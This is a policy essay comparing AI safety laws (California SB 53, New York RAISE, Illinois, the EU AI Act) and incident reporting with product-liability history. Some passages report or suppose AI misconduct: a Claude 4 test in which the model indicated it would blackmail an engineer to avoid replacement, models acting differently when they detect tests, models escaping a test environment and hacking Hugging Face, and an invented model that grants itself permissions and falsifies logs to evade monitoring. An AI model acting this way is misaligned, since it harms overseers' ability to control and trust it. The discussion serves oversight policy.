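The assessments cover only catastrophic risks. SB 53 limits these to risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. A hundred separate suicides would not qualify, so SB 53 would not have required a test for the kind of harm the Raines allege even if it had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

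New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and in July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first state law to require them. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but has no power to approve or block a release.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the serious risks they find. An official code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly with that code in mind, and the framework includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The developer makes this decision, and no EU official has to approve the model before its release.

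There is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy while nobody is sure what good rules would be. Because AI companies have much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies help check. Sharkey makes a similar argument for lawsuits, but disclosure doesn't have to wait for an injury.

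Tests can also change how a company releases a model when no official has to approve the release. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was its first to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. It initially gave access only to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A lawsuit could not have prompted this precaution, because the model had not yet harmed anyone.

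### The missing risk tiers

The same release led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had done the assessments it promised. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control) and giving it a risk tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the safety documents for these models contained no tiers.

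OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published evaluations under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. This is a partial answer, since those evaluations included the cybersecurity finding about Astra. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, which matters because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment.

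The accusation is a watchdog's reading of the law, not a finding by a court or regulator. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control without publishing the result. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries so that outsiders can tell whether such assessments were done, but they can't tell from the safety documents in this case.

In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its policy required for high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the policy's wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own rule can also interpret it afterwards. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide until Merrell answered her questions, but the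 penalty that Forlini describes for violating SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, comes after a company has broken the law.

### Harms that AI tests miss

Even an honest and careful developer tests mainly for harms it has thought of. Massengill's laboratory checked its drug's flavor but not its toxicity. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but the results for longer conversations that the Raines cite appeared in August 2025, four months after Adam's death. On the Raines' reading, a developer that tested only single questions would have seen no problem. The four dangers in OpenAI's 2026 framework don't obviously include self-harm by a single user, although the company tests for it separately.

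Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even sophisticated risk assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use an AI system. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how many harms tests miss. It also allows for tests to improve. Once someone has identified the danger of long conversations, for example, every developer can test for it, so testing should be better at preventing a harm from recurring than at preventing it the first time.

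AI models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a pill works the same way in a trial as it does at home. A language model responds to everything in its input, which can include clues that a scenario is artificial. The California committee's analysis describes an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Such a test can expose dangerous behavior without hurting anyone, but a model that recognizes the setup may behave differently than it would in real use.

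A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. But if it behaves better during tests, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more of the same tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Drug researchers often don't tell patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because knowing could affect the results. AI testers have to hide from the model that it is being tested at all, which becomes harder as models get better at spotting clues. Testers can make tests more realistic by basing them on records of real conversations. They can also measure how the model behaves with real users, but only after the company has released it.

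## The case for compulsory incident reports

A developer can't see how a model behaves with real users until the model is released. By then, pre-release testing is over, and any lawsuit may be months or years away. Incident-reporting laws are meant to cover the period in between.

### Events that never become lawsuits

The Raines' complaint became public 137 days after their son's death. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and the shortest deadline in the EU's AI Act is two days. Companies can meet such deadlines because they don't have to find a lawyer or prove what caused the event before they file. But the deadlines run from the day the company learns of the event, so harms that it is slow to notice will still be reported late.

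Reports can also cover injuries to people who will never sue. A lawyer working for a share of the award can't spend much on a $3,000 injury, but a company that has already recorded a hundred such injuries can report them all at little extra cost. The company can also report injuries whose victims never learned that AI was involved.

Near misses are the clearest case for compulsory reports. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records, and a technician restores them from a backup an hour later. Nobody has an injury to sue over. But the next hospital to use the agent may not have a backup, and would benefit from knowing what happened.

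An authority can also combine reports from several companies, as US regulators do with crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Suppose the models of five developers share a fault that causes an average of 0.6 incidents per company per year. If the incidents are independent, the number a company sees in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and its chance of seeing two or more is 1 − 1.6*e*⁻⁰·⁶, or about 12 percent. An authority that hears from all five companies should expect three incidents a year, and its chance of seeing two or more is 1 − 4*e*⁻³, or about 80 percent. A company might dismiss one strange incident as a fluke, but an official who reads about similar incidents at two companies has a reason to ask the other three whether they have seen any.

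### How aviation gets pilots to report their mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

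The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such events. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over running it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database.

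People who report get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It can still record the violation. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a reason to file even if nobody else noticed. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, nearly all about events that hurt nobody and that no court would have examined.

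Aviation is an imperfect argument for compulsory reports because much of its incident reporting is voluntary. The compulsory part is much narrower. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Aviation's record therefore supports a legal duty to report the worst events, combined with protection for people who volunteer the rest, but it doesn't show that a legal duty alone would make people candid.

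The people who report are also different. A pilot who reports a confusing chart may be protecting their own life, and usually gives away none of their employer's secrets. AI laws require the company to report, and it may fear bad publicity, fines or lawsuits. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is an employee who reports a danger. SB 53 protects these employees from retaliation only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

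GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from a research group, recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements for AI developers that report early and candidly. How much the public gives up under such an arrangement depends on what it protects a company from. The aviation system limits the FAA's penalties but doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. An AI version could waive a regulator's fine if the company reports promptly, while still letting victims sue. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would then gain little by being candid.

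### "Trust but verify"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and asked a group of researchers what the state should do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". SB 53 followed from their work. In the law's findings, the legislature states that incident reporting lets the government watch what AI does after release and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

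*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the choice between regulating too early and too late an "evidence dilemma". A reporting duty lets the state act early with a fairly low risk of being wrong, because it commits the state to finding out about a danger but not to a remedy. If reports showed that AI agents often escaped from one kind of test environment, legislators could write a rule about that kind of environment. If companies looked properly for such escapes and had none to report, the rule might be unnecessary.

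Some opponents of detailed regulation support compulsory reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Mandatory transparency also avoids some of the objections to lawsuits, since a company can comply without guessing what a jury will later consider reasonable.

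SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying that they comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other a registry of AI auditors. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the independent organisations, so for now an official who receives no reports can't easily tell whether there were no incidents or some went unreported.

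### What California, New York and Illinois require

The reporting duty in SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It doesn't matter how much revenue the developer has, although several of the law's other duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million a year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

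1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

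A theft of model weights or a loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person. If no one is hurt, the theft isn't reportable, however valuable the model. The law doesn't define "loss of control" or make clear how much harm must follow when a catastrophic risk materializes. A company could argue that a disaster below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage doesn't count, while the state could argue that the danger was catastrophic even if few people died.

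Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that companies must report even when it causes no harm. According to the committee's analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some other kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". The change spared companies from reporting many events of uncertain importance, but it also excluded many near misses, the kind of event that safety investigators in aviation learn from.

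The developer must report the incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't require the form to cover the cause or the number of people using the model, so officials couldn't calculate an incident rate from the required answers alone.

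The public will see very little of these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that combines the incidents without naming the companies. There are so few developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it describes. Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

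New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to a November 2026 report by The Paypers, a financial technology news site. The reports go to the state, which is setting up an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The office will publish annual reports, but the law doesn't give the public each company's report as it arrives. An early version of the act tied reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). New York will therefore hear about the same events as California, up to 12 days sooner.

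Illinois has also passed a law requiring large frontier developers to report incidents. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, unlike SB 53, requires annual independent audits, which begin a year later. An auditor who looks through a company's records might find an incident that the company failed to report.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by the harm it has done. The term covers an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't require the AI to have escaped human control.

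Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. They have at most two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. A company must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system was involved or, for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. This standard is much lower than a court would apply, so authorities should learn of real harms sooner but also receive more false alarms.

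The timetable for these duties has been uncertain. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Those rules determine which systems count as high-risk under Article 73, so delaying them would also delay most of the article's practical effect.

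A separate duty has applied to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and sometimes to national authorities too. The EU's code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days for roughly the same harms as Article 73, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after such a report, and developers don't have to share the lessons routinely with their competitors. Neither EU duty requires officials to publish the reports.

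### Two invented incidents

Suppose a developer uses one of its frontier models to maintain the company's computers. During ordinary work, the model gives itself permissions it isn't supposed to have, then falsifies the logs so that the monitoring software reports nothing unusual. An engineer notices on March 3. No one has been hurt, and no data has left the company.

This incident is probably reportable in California, because the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and did so outside a test. If the developer also concludes that the behavior shows a materially higher risk of a model evading control and causing a catastrophe, it has until March 18 to report. The developer makes that judgment initially, and a company that thinks the model was only finding a shortcut might decide differently. The incident probably falls outside the EU's definition of a serious incident because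 it harmed nobody.

Now suppose a chatbot built on the same model tells people who take a common heart drug to double their dose. Over three months, 60 of them go to hospital in different cities and four die. California's definition excludes these deaths. No one stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and the model didn't deceive the developer. More than 50 people were seriously injured, but their injuries came from separate conversations, and SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. Bad medical advice also doesn't qualify, because the incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

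In the EU, any one of these deaths would be a serious incident. If the model is powerful enough to fall under the duty for general-purpose models, the code of practice would give its developer 10 days to report the death after learning of the model's involvement. California would learn about a deceptive model that has hurt nobody, and the EU would learn about a helpful-sounding one that has killed four people, but each would be likely to miss the other's case.

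The same exclusion applies to the injuries alleged in most chatbot lawsuits. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE would require a developer to report an individual suicide, such as Adam Raine's, after ordinary use of a chatbot, though California has a separate law for companion chatbots. Officials who saw only the reports filed under SB 53 and RAISE could conclude that chatbots had injured nobody, even with hundreds of such cases in the courts.

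### Attempts to widen SB 53

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in the law's coverage of catastrophic risks too. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state and the public heard about it because the companies chose to disclose it.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes the company's proposed definition as narrow. It would cover behavior that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" means that the definition would include some near misses. But it would exclude the hypothetical model that falsified its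 developer's logs, because that model's actions did not affect another company.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked officials for recommendations on extending SB 53's definition of a reportable incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting proposals, announced on November 18 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include more incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the legislature acts, SB 53 still requires developers to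 report only its four original kinds of incident.

GovAI would go further than OpenAI. It wants mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of serious cases. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. This requirement would matter even if the definition stayed the same, because investigators can't use logs the company has deleted to reconstruct what an agent did.

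A broader duty would give officials more reports to read, and if companies must send in every odd output, the important ones may get lost. Sidhu and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over this. Supporters of broad reporting reply that some harms look trivial one at a time and serious only when added up. In the case of the invented dosage errors, a single hospital would see just one patient who took too much medicine.

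### Incidents that nobody detects

A company can only report an incident that somebody has noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Those were service failures, so the figure doesn't measure the share of injuries that monitors miss. I would be surprised if that share were lower, because software can detect that a server has stopped responding more easily than it can detect that a user followed bad advice and went to hospital.

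The evidence of an incident may also be spread across several organisations. In the dosage example, the hospitals know about the overdoses, the company that runs the chatbot has the conversations, and the developer of the underlying model may have neither. Logging more conversations would help investigators, but it would mean keeping more of what users said in private. More sensitive monitors would raise more false alarms, and staff who have to check every alert may start to overlook the real ones.

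Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries routinely use them to detect hazards. They also found that official forms leave basic terms undefined. The European Commission's template, for example, asks when an incident ended without specifying whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day people stopped being harmed. Two companies could give different dates for identical events, and anyone comparing how quickly they responded would be misled.

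There is also no agreed way to count incidents. The 60 overdoses could count as one incident, because they share a cause, or as 60, because each harmed a different person. A rise in incidents from one annual summary to the next might therefore reflect only a change in how companies count.

Members of the public can fill some of the gaps in detection. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal where anyone can report a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports from developers, but lets it decide whether to review those from anyone else.

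## Which finds harms sooner: four products

Plaintiffs' lawyers knew years before the US government that some Firestone tyres were coming apart, as supporters of lawsuits would predict. But very little of what they knew reached the government, and Firestone kept selling the tyres. A comparison of speed therefore has to cover both the time from the first injury until somebody has a usable record, meaning one that identifies the product and the kind of injury, and the time from that record to a recall. The histories of Firestone's tyres, a General Motors (GM) ignition switch, the painkiller Vioxx and Tesla's Autopilot are detailed enough to estimate both.

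### Firestone tyres

Firestone began making the tyres in 1991, mainly for the Ford Explorer, a sport utility vehicle. At high speed, the tread and outer steel belt could peel off, and the driver could lose control. The first known death and the first lawsuits date from 1992, according to CBS News' *Hush Money?*. A Firestone document that a judge later unsealed shows that customers returned more than 1,400 tyres from one plant that year because of known or suspected belt separations.

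The lawsuits accumulated slowly. Claybrook (2000), in *Firestone Tire Defect and Ford Explorer Rollovers*, counted at least five by 1993, 15 by the end of 1996 and 59 by the end of 1999. Joan Claybrook ran the consumer group Public Citizen and had once headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. Sue Bailey, who headed NHTSA in 2000, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that neither the companies nor the plaintiffs' lawyers had reported the early suits to the agency. No rule required them to, and almost all the settlements included secrecy terms.

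In 2001 the New York Times reported that people working on the lawsuits had known of the tyre defect by 1996 and had not told the regulator, NHTSA. Strategic Safety, a consulting firm, objected in *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article* (The Auto Channel, 2001). The firm said it began looking into the failures in 1996 but had found only about 30 cases by 1998, all in public lawsuits or complaints. Just Auto reported that the firm also said NHTSA's public database contained 36 complaints about tyre failures on Explorers and Ranger pickups by June 1999. Even on this account, the firm first took the pattern to journalists, in 1998, and was discussing it with NHTSA only some months before the agency opened an investigation in May 2000.

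NHTSA's searches help explain how the agency missed the pattern in complaints it already had. A search by tyre model for complaints received by the end of 1998 found 14, only one of which mentioned tread separation. In spring 2000 an investigator searched more broadly because she already suspected the tyres. She read the summaries of every Firestone complaint and every tyre complaint about an Explorer, and found 32 relevant reports from the same period. The agency later established that 15 of them involved tread separation.

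The first usable record to reach NHTSA came from an insurer, State Farm, which e-mailed the agency in July 1998 about 21 claims involving the tyres, including two deaths. Insurance Journal reported that the company also telephoned in mid-1999. NHTSA filed the e-mail without entering the claims in its complaint database, and at the hearing Bailey agreed that the agency could have begun an initial assessment in 1998 if it had seen a trend. State Farm had noticed the failures through its routine work of paying claims, not through a lawsuit or a test, and it had no legal duty to report them.

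Bailey's defence was that the numbers looked small. By the end of 1999 NHTSA had received 46 reports in nine years for 47 million tyres, or roughly one per million, and it had hundreds of complaints about other makes. But this rate divides the failures that drivers happened to report by all the tyres ever made. A chart at the hearing showed 772 claims to Firestone in 1999 alone. The agency would have learned more by comparing the Explorer with similar vehicles. Claybrook cites a New York Times analysis that found fatal crashes in Explorers from 1995 to 1998 were nearly three times as likely to be tyre-related as those in other vehicles, and says NHTSA never did this simple analysis.

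A Houston television station, KHOU, eventually alerted the country. It began investigating in December 1999, according to Poynter (2002), and broadcast its story on February 7, 2000. Viewers, other journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers then sent reports to NHTSA. The agency opened its investigation on May 2 with 90 complaints and four reported deaths. It suggested a recall on August 4, and five days later Firestone announced that it would recall 14.4 million tyres, fewer than half of which were still on the road. By August 31 NHTSA had 1,400 complaints and reports of 88 deaths. The totals rose because many people with older injuries had learned where to report them, not because the tyres had suddenly become more dangerous that summer.

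The recall came about eight years after the first lawsuits but only six months after the broadcast. By September 2001 the agency's database contained reports of 192 deaths.

Safety tests did no better than complaints at revealing the defect. The tyres passed NHTSA's endurance and high-speed tests in 1997, under a standard that dated from 1968. The high-speed test was run at 32 pounds per square inch, although Ford told Explorer owners to inflate the tyres to 26. A test of new tyres could easily miss the defect at any pressure, because the treads rarely separated until a tyre had been in use for at least three years, according to NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001). The agency found the cracks by examining used tyres from the hot southern states where most of the failures happened.

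Ford and its critics disagree about when the company knew of the tyre defect. *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), a report for Congress, quotes Ford's testimony that it did not know of a defect until Firestone gave it confidential claims data in July 2000. But in January 1998 a Ford manager in the United Arab Emirates wrote to colleagues that Firestone might not be "telling us the whole story", and in 1999 Ford began replacing the tyres on Explorers around the Arabian Gulf. Ford had no duty to tell NHTSA about a replacement campaign abroad. Claybrook cites Firestone documents that show a large jump in tread-separation claims in 1997 and 1998.

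### The GM ignition switch

Later in 2000 Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act to give NHTSA information it had lacked. Manufacturers had to send the agency every claim or notice of a death or injury, along with quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage. They also had to report foreign recalls of similar products. If these early-warning reports had been required in the 1990s, NHTSA would have heard about the Firestone injury claims without anyone having to volunteer them.

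The GM ignition switch was a severe test of the new system. The switch turned too easily, so a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM fitted the switch to the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models.

NHTSA had evidence of the ignition switch problem for more than a decade before the recall. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) traces the first complaint to September 2003, when an Ion driver reported that the engine had shut off three times after a knee hit the keys. A contractor filed the complaint partly under headlights. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner wrote to the agency that the slightest touch on the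 switch could turn off the car. Another complaint that month described a Cobalt crash in which someone was injured and the airbags did not open, but it gave too little detail to link the crash to the switch.

Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected vehicles, and about 90 of them mentioned at least one death. Over almost the same period, consumers sent the agency 9,266 complaints about those vehicles, and only three mentioned a death. Not all these deaths involved the switch, but the comparison suggests that the regulator learned from compulsory reports about serious cases that consumers' complaints mostly left out.

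In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper concluded that the ignition switch was probably the reason the airbags had not deployed in a fatal Cobalt crash. The trooper had noticed that the ignition was in the "accessory" position and had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt switches turning off on the road. GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007. Two of the agency's staff reviewed it, but neither noted its explanation for the airbag failure.

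That September a NHTSA screener, one of the staff who look for defects worth investigating, proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, which the screener had linked to 29 crashes and four deaths. In November a panel turned the proposal down without recording why. Staff later told the inspector general that the panel had blamed the failures on drivers not wearing seat belts and on cars leaving the road. An airbag specialist had also argued that the complaint rate was similar to that for comparable cars. The agency was supposed to keep watching the issue, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2010 another screener decided against reviving the proposal after the specialist found that complaints were falling. As with Firestone, NHTSA was relying on a rate that depended on how many people chose to report problems.

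GM's engineers had known about the stalling since the cars went into production but did not treat it as a safety problem. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate the delay, found that engineers in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. In 2007 staff began to recognize that Cobalt airbags were failing, and by 2011 they suspected the switch.

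Their investigation stalled because they could not explain why Cobalts from model year 2008 onwards had far fewer of these accidents with supposedly the same switch. The engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger version in April 2006 without giving it a new part number, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). When GM's safety engineers asked whether the switch had changed, the same engineer told them it had not.

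A lawsuit provided the answer. Jennifer Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her Cobalt stalled on a wet road, and her parents sued GM in June 2011. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how an expert for the plaintiffs X-rayed switches from two model years and found that they were different. The lawyers could then question the engineer under oath, and in a 2013 deposition he said he did not recall authorizing the change, according to Fortune's *GM recall issues run long deep and wide* (2014). Valukas concluded that GM's staff finally understood what had happened only because the expert had compared the switches.

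Even then GM took another ten months to announce a recall. It settled with the Meltons for $5 million in September 2013 and recalled about 600,000 vehicles in February 2014. A protective order covered the documents in the case. After the recall, the Meltons' lawyer, Lance Cooper, decided to break it and wrote to NHTSA that GM had known of the defect for longer than it admitted and had recalled too few cars. The recall grew to 2.6 million vehicles. GM's switches were eventually linked to 124 deaths, according to a Reuters investigation published by Claims Journal. Kevin Vincent, then NHTSA's chief lawyer, told Reuters that the agency "could have acted sooner" with the evidence from the Melton case.

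Vincent may be right, but NHTSA had a usable record of the hazard by June 2007, four years before the Meltons sued, so the lawsuit did not find the danger first. It did establish the mechanism, which GM's own investigators had failed to do, and it showed what the company had known. Without the lawsuit, NHTSA might well have left the reports in its database even longer.

The reporting system itself caused some of the delay. Manufacturers filed quarterly, so a report could be months old when it arrived, and screeners told the inspector general that they relied on the data less for that reason. In 2012 GM began sending documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's analysis software could not read. Over the next year and a half the agency received 13 field reports about Cobalt airbags that may have involved the ignition switch, and its staff reviewed one of them before the recall. One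 employee did the first screening of about 330 consumer complaints a day, alongside other work.

NHTSA can still be slow after it opens an investigation. An audit covered by Insurance Journal in 2023 found that the agency had missed its own deadlines in 26 of the 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to evaluate its early-warning data and identify improvements.

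### Vioxx

With the tyres and the switch, the hard part was connecting scattered failures. Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in the United States in May 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common anyway that the hard part here was showing, in a lawsuit or an incident report, that the drug was responsible.

The first strong evidence came from a Merck trial called VIGOR. The company gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen, to find out which was easier on the stomach. By March 2000 Merck knew that the Vioxx group had suffered more heart attacks; the published rates were 0.4 percent for Vioxx and 0.1 percent for naproxen. Because no one took a placebo, the trial could not show whether Vioxx had caused the extra heart attacks or naproxen had prevented heart attacks in the other group. Merck favoured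 the second explanation, which would have required naproxen to prevent about three-quarters of the heart attacks that would otherwise have happened. The FDA had the results in 2000 but did not add the heart findings to the drug's label until April 2002.

A second trial, APPROVe, confirmed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had randomly assigned 2,586 patients to Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug could stop growths in the colon from coming back. Of the 1,287 who took Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 who took the placebo. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004.

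Some patients sued before Merck withdrew Vioxx, but the mass litigation came afterward. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims. The company's own trial, APPROVe, therefore revealed the harm years before the courts did. Merck began the trial when Vioxx was already on sale, hoping to sell the drug for a new purpose, and not because a regulator required a safety test before release. If Merck had not been looking for a new use, the decisive evidence might have come much later.

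In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* announced that the VIGOR article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. They relied on an internal memorandum from July 2000 that had emerged in the lawsuits. It showed that at least two of the authors knew of the three cases months before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date for counting such events. The FDA already had the three cases and had made them public in 2001, so the disclosure mattered more to the journal's readers than to the regulator.

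In a 2008 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used litigation documents to study two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. An internal Merck analysis from April 2001 had found significantly more deaths among those who took the drug. The company's report to the FDA that July used a different method, which left out deaths that occurred well after patients stopped treatment and made the difference look smaller. Merck rejected the criticism. If Psaty and Kronmal are right, discovery revealed a difference in deaths that the FDA had not seen clearly at the time, but only years after the drug had left the market.

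### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot uses AI to steer a Tesla and control its speed. The driver is supposed to keep watching the road, and the main danger is that they stop. In May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla told NHTSA about the crash, and by June 30 the agency had announced an investigation. The company, the regulator and the public learned of the fatal crash in less than two months, much faster than they learned of harms from the other three products.

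Agreeing on what to do took far longer. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Autopilot's design had let the driver pay too little attention for too long. The board recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, but it cannot order a recall.

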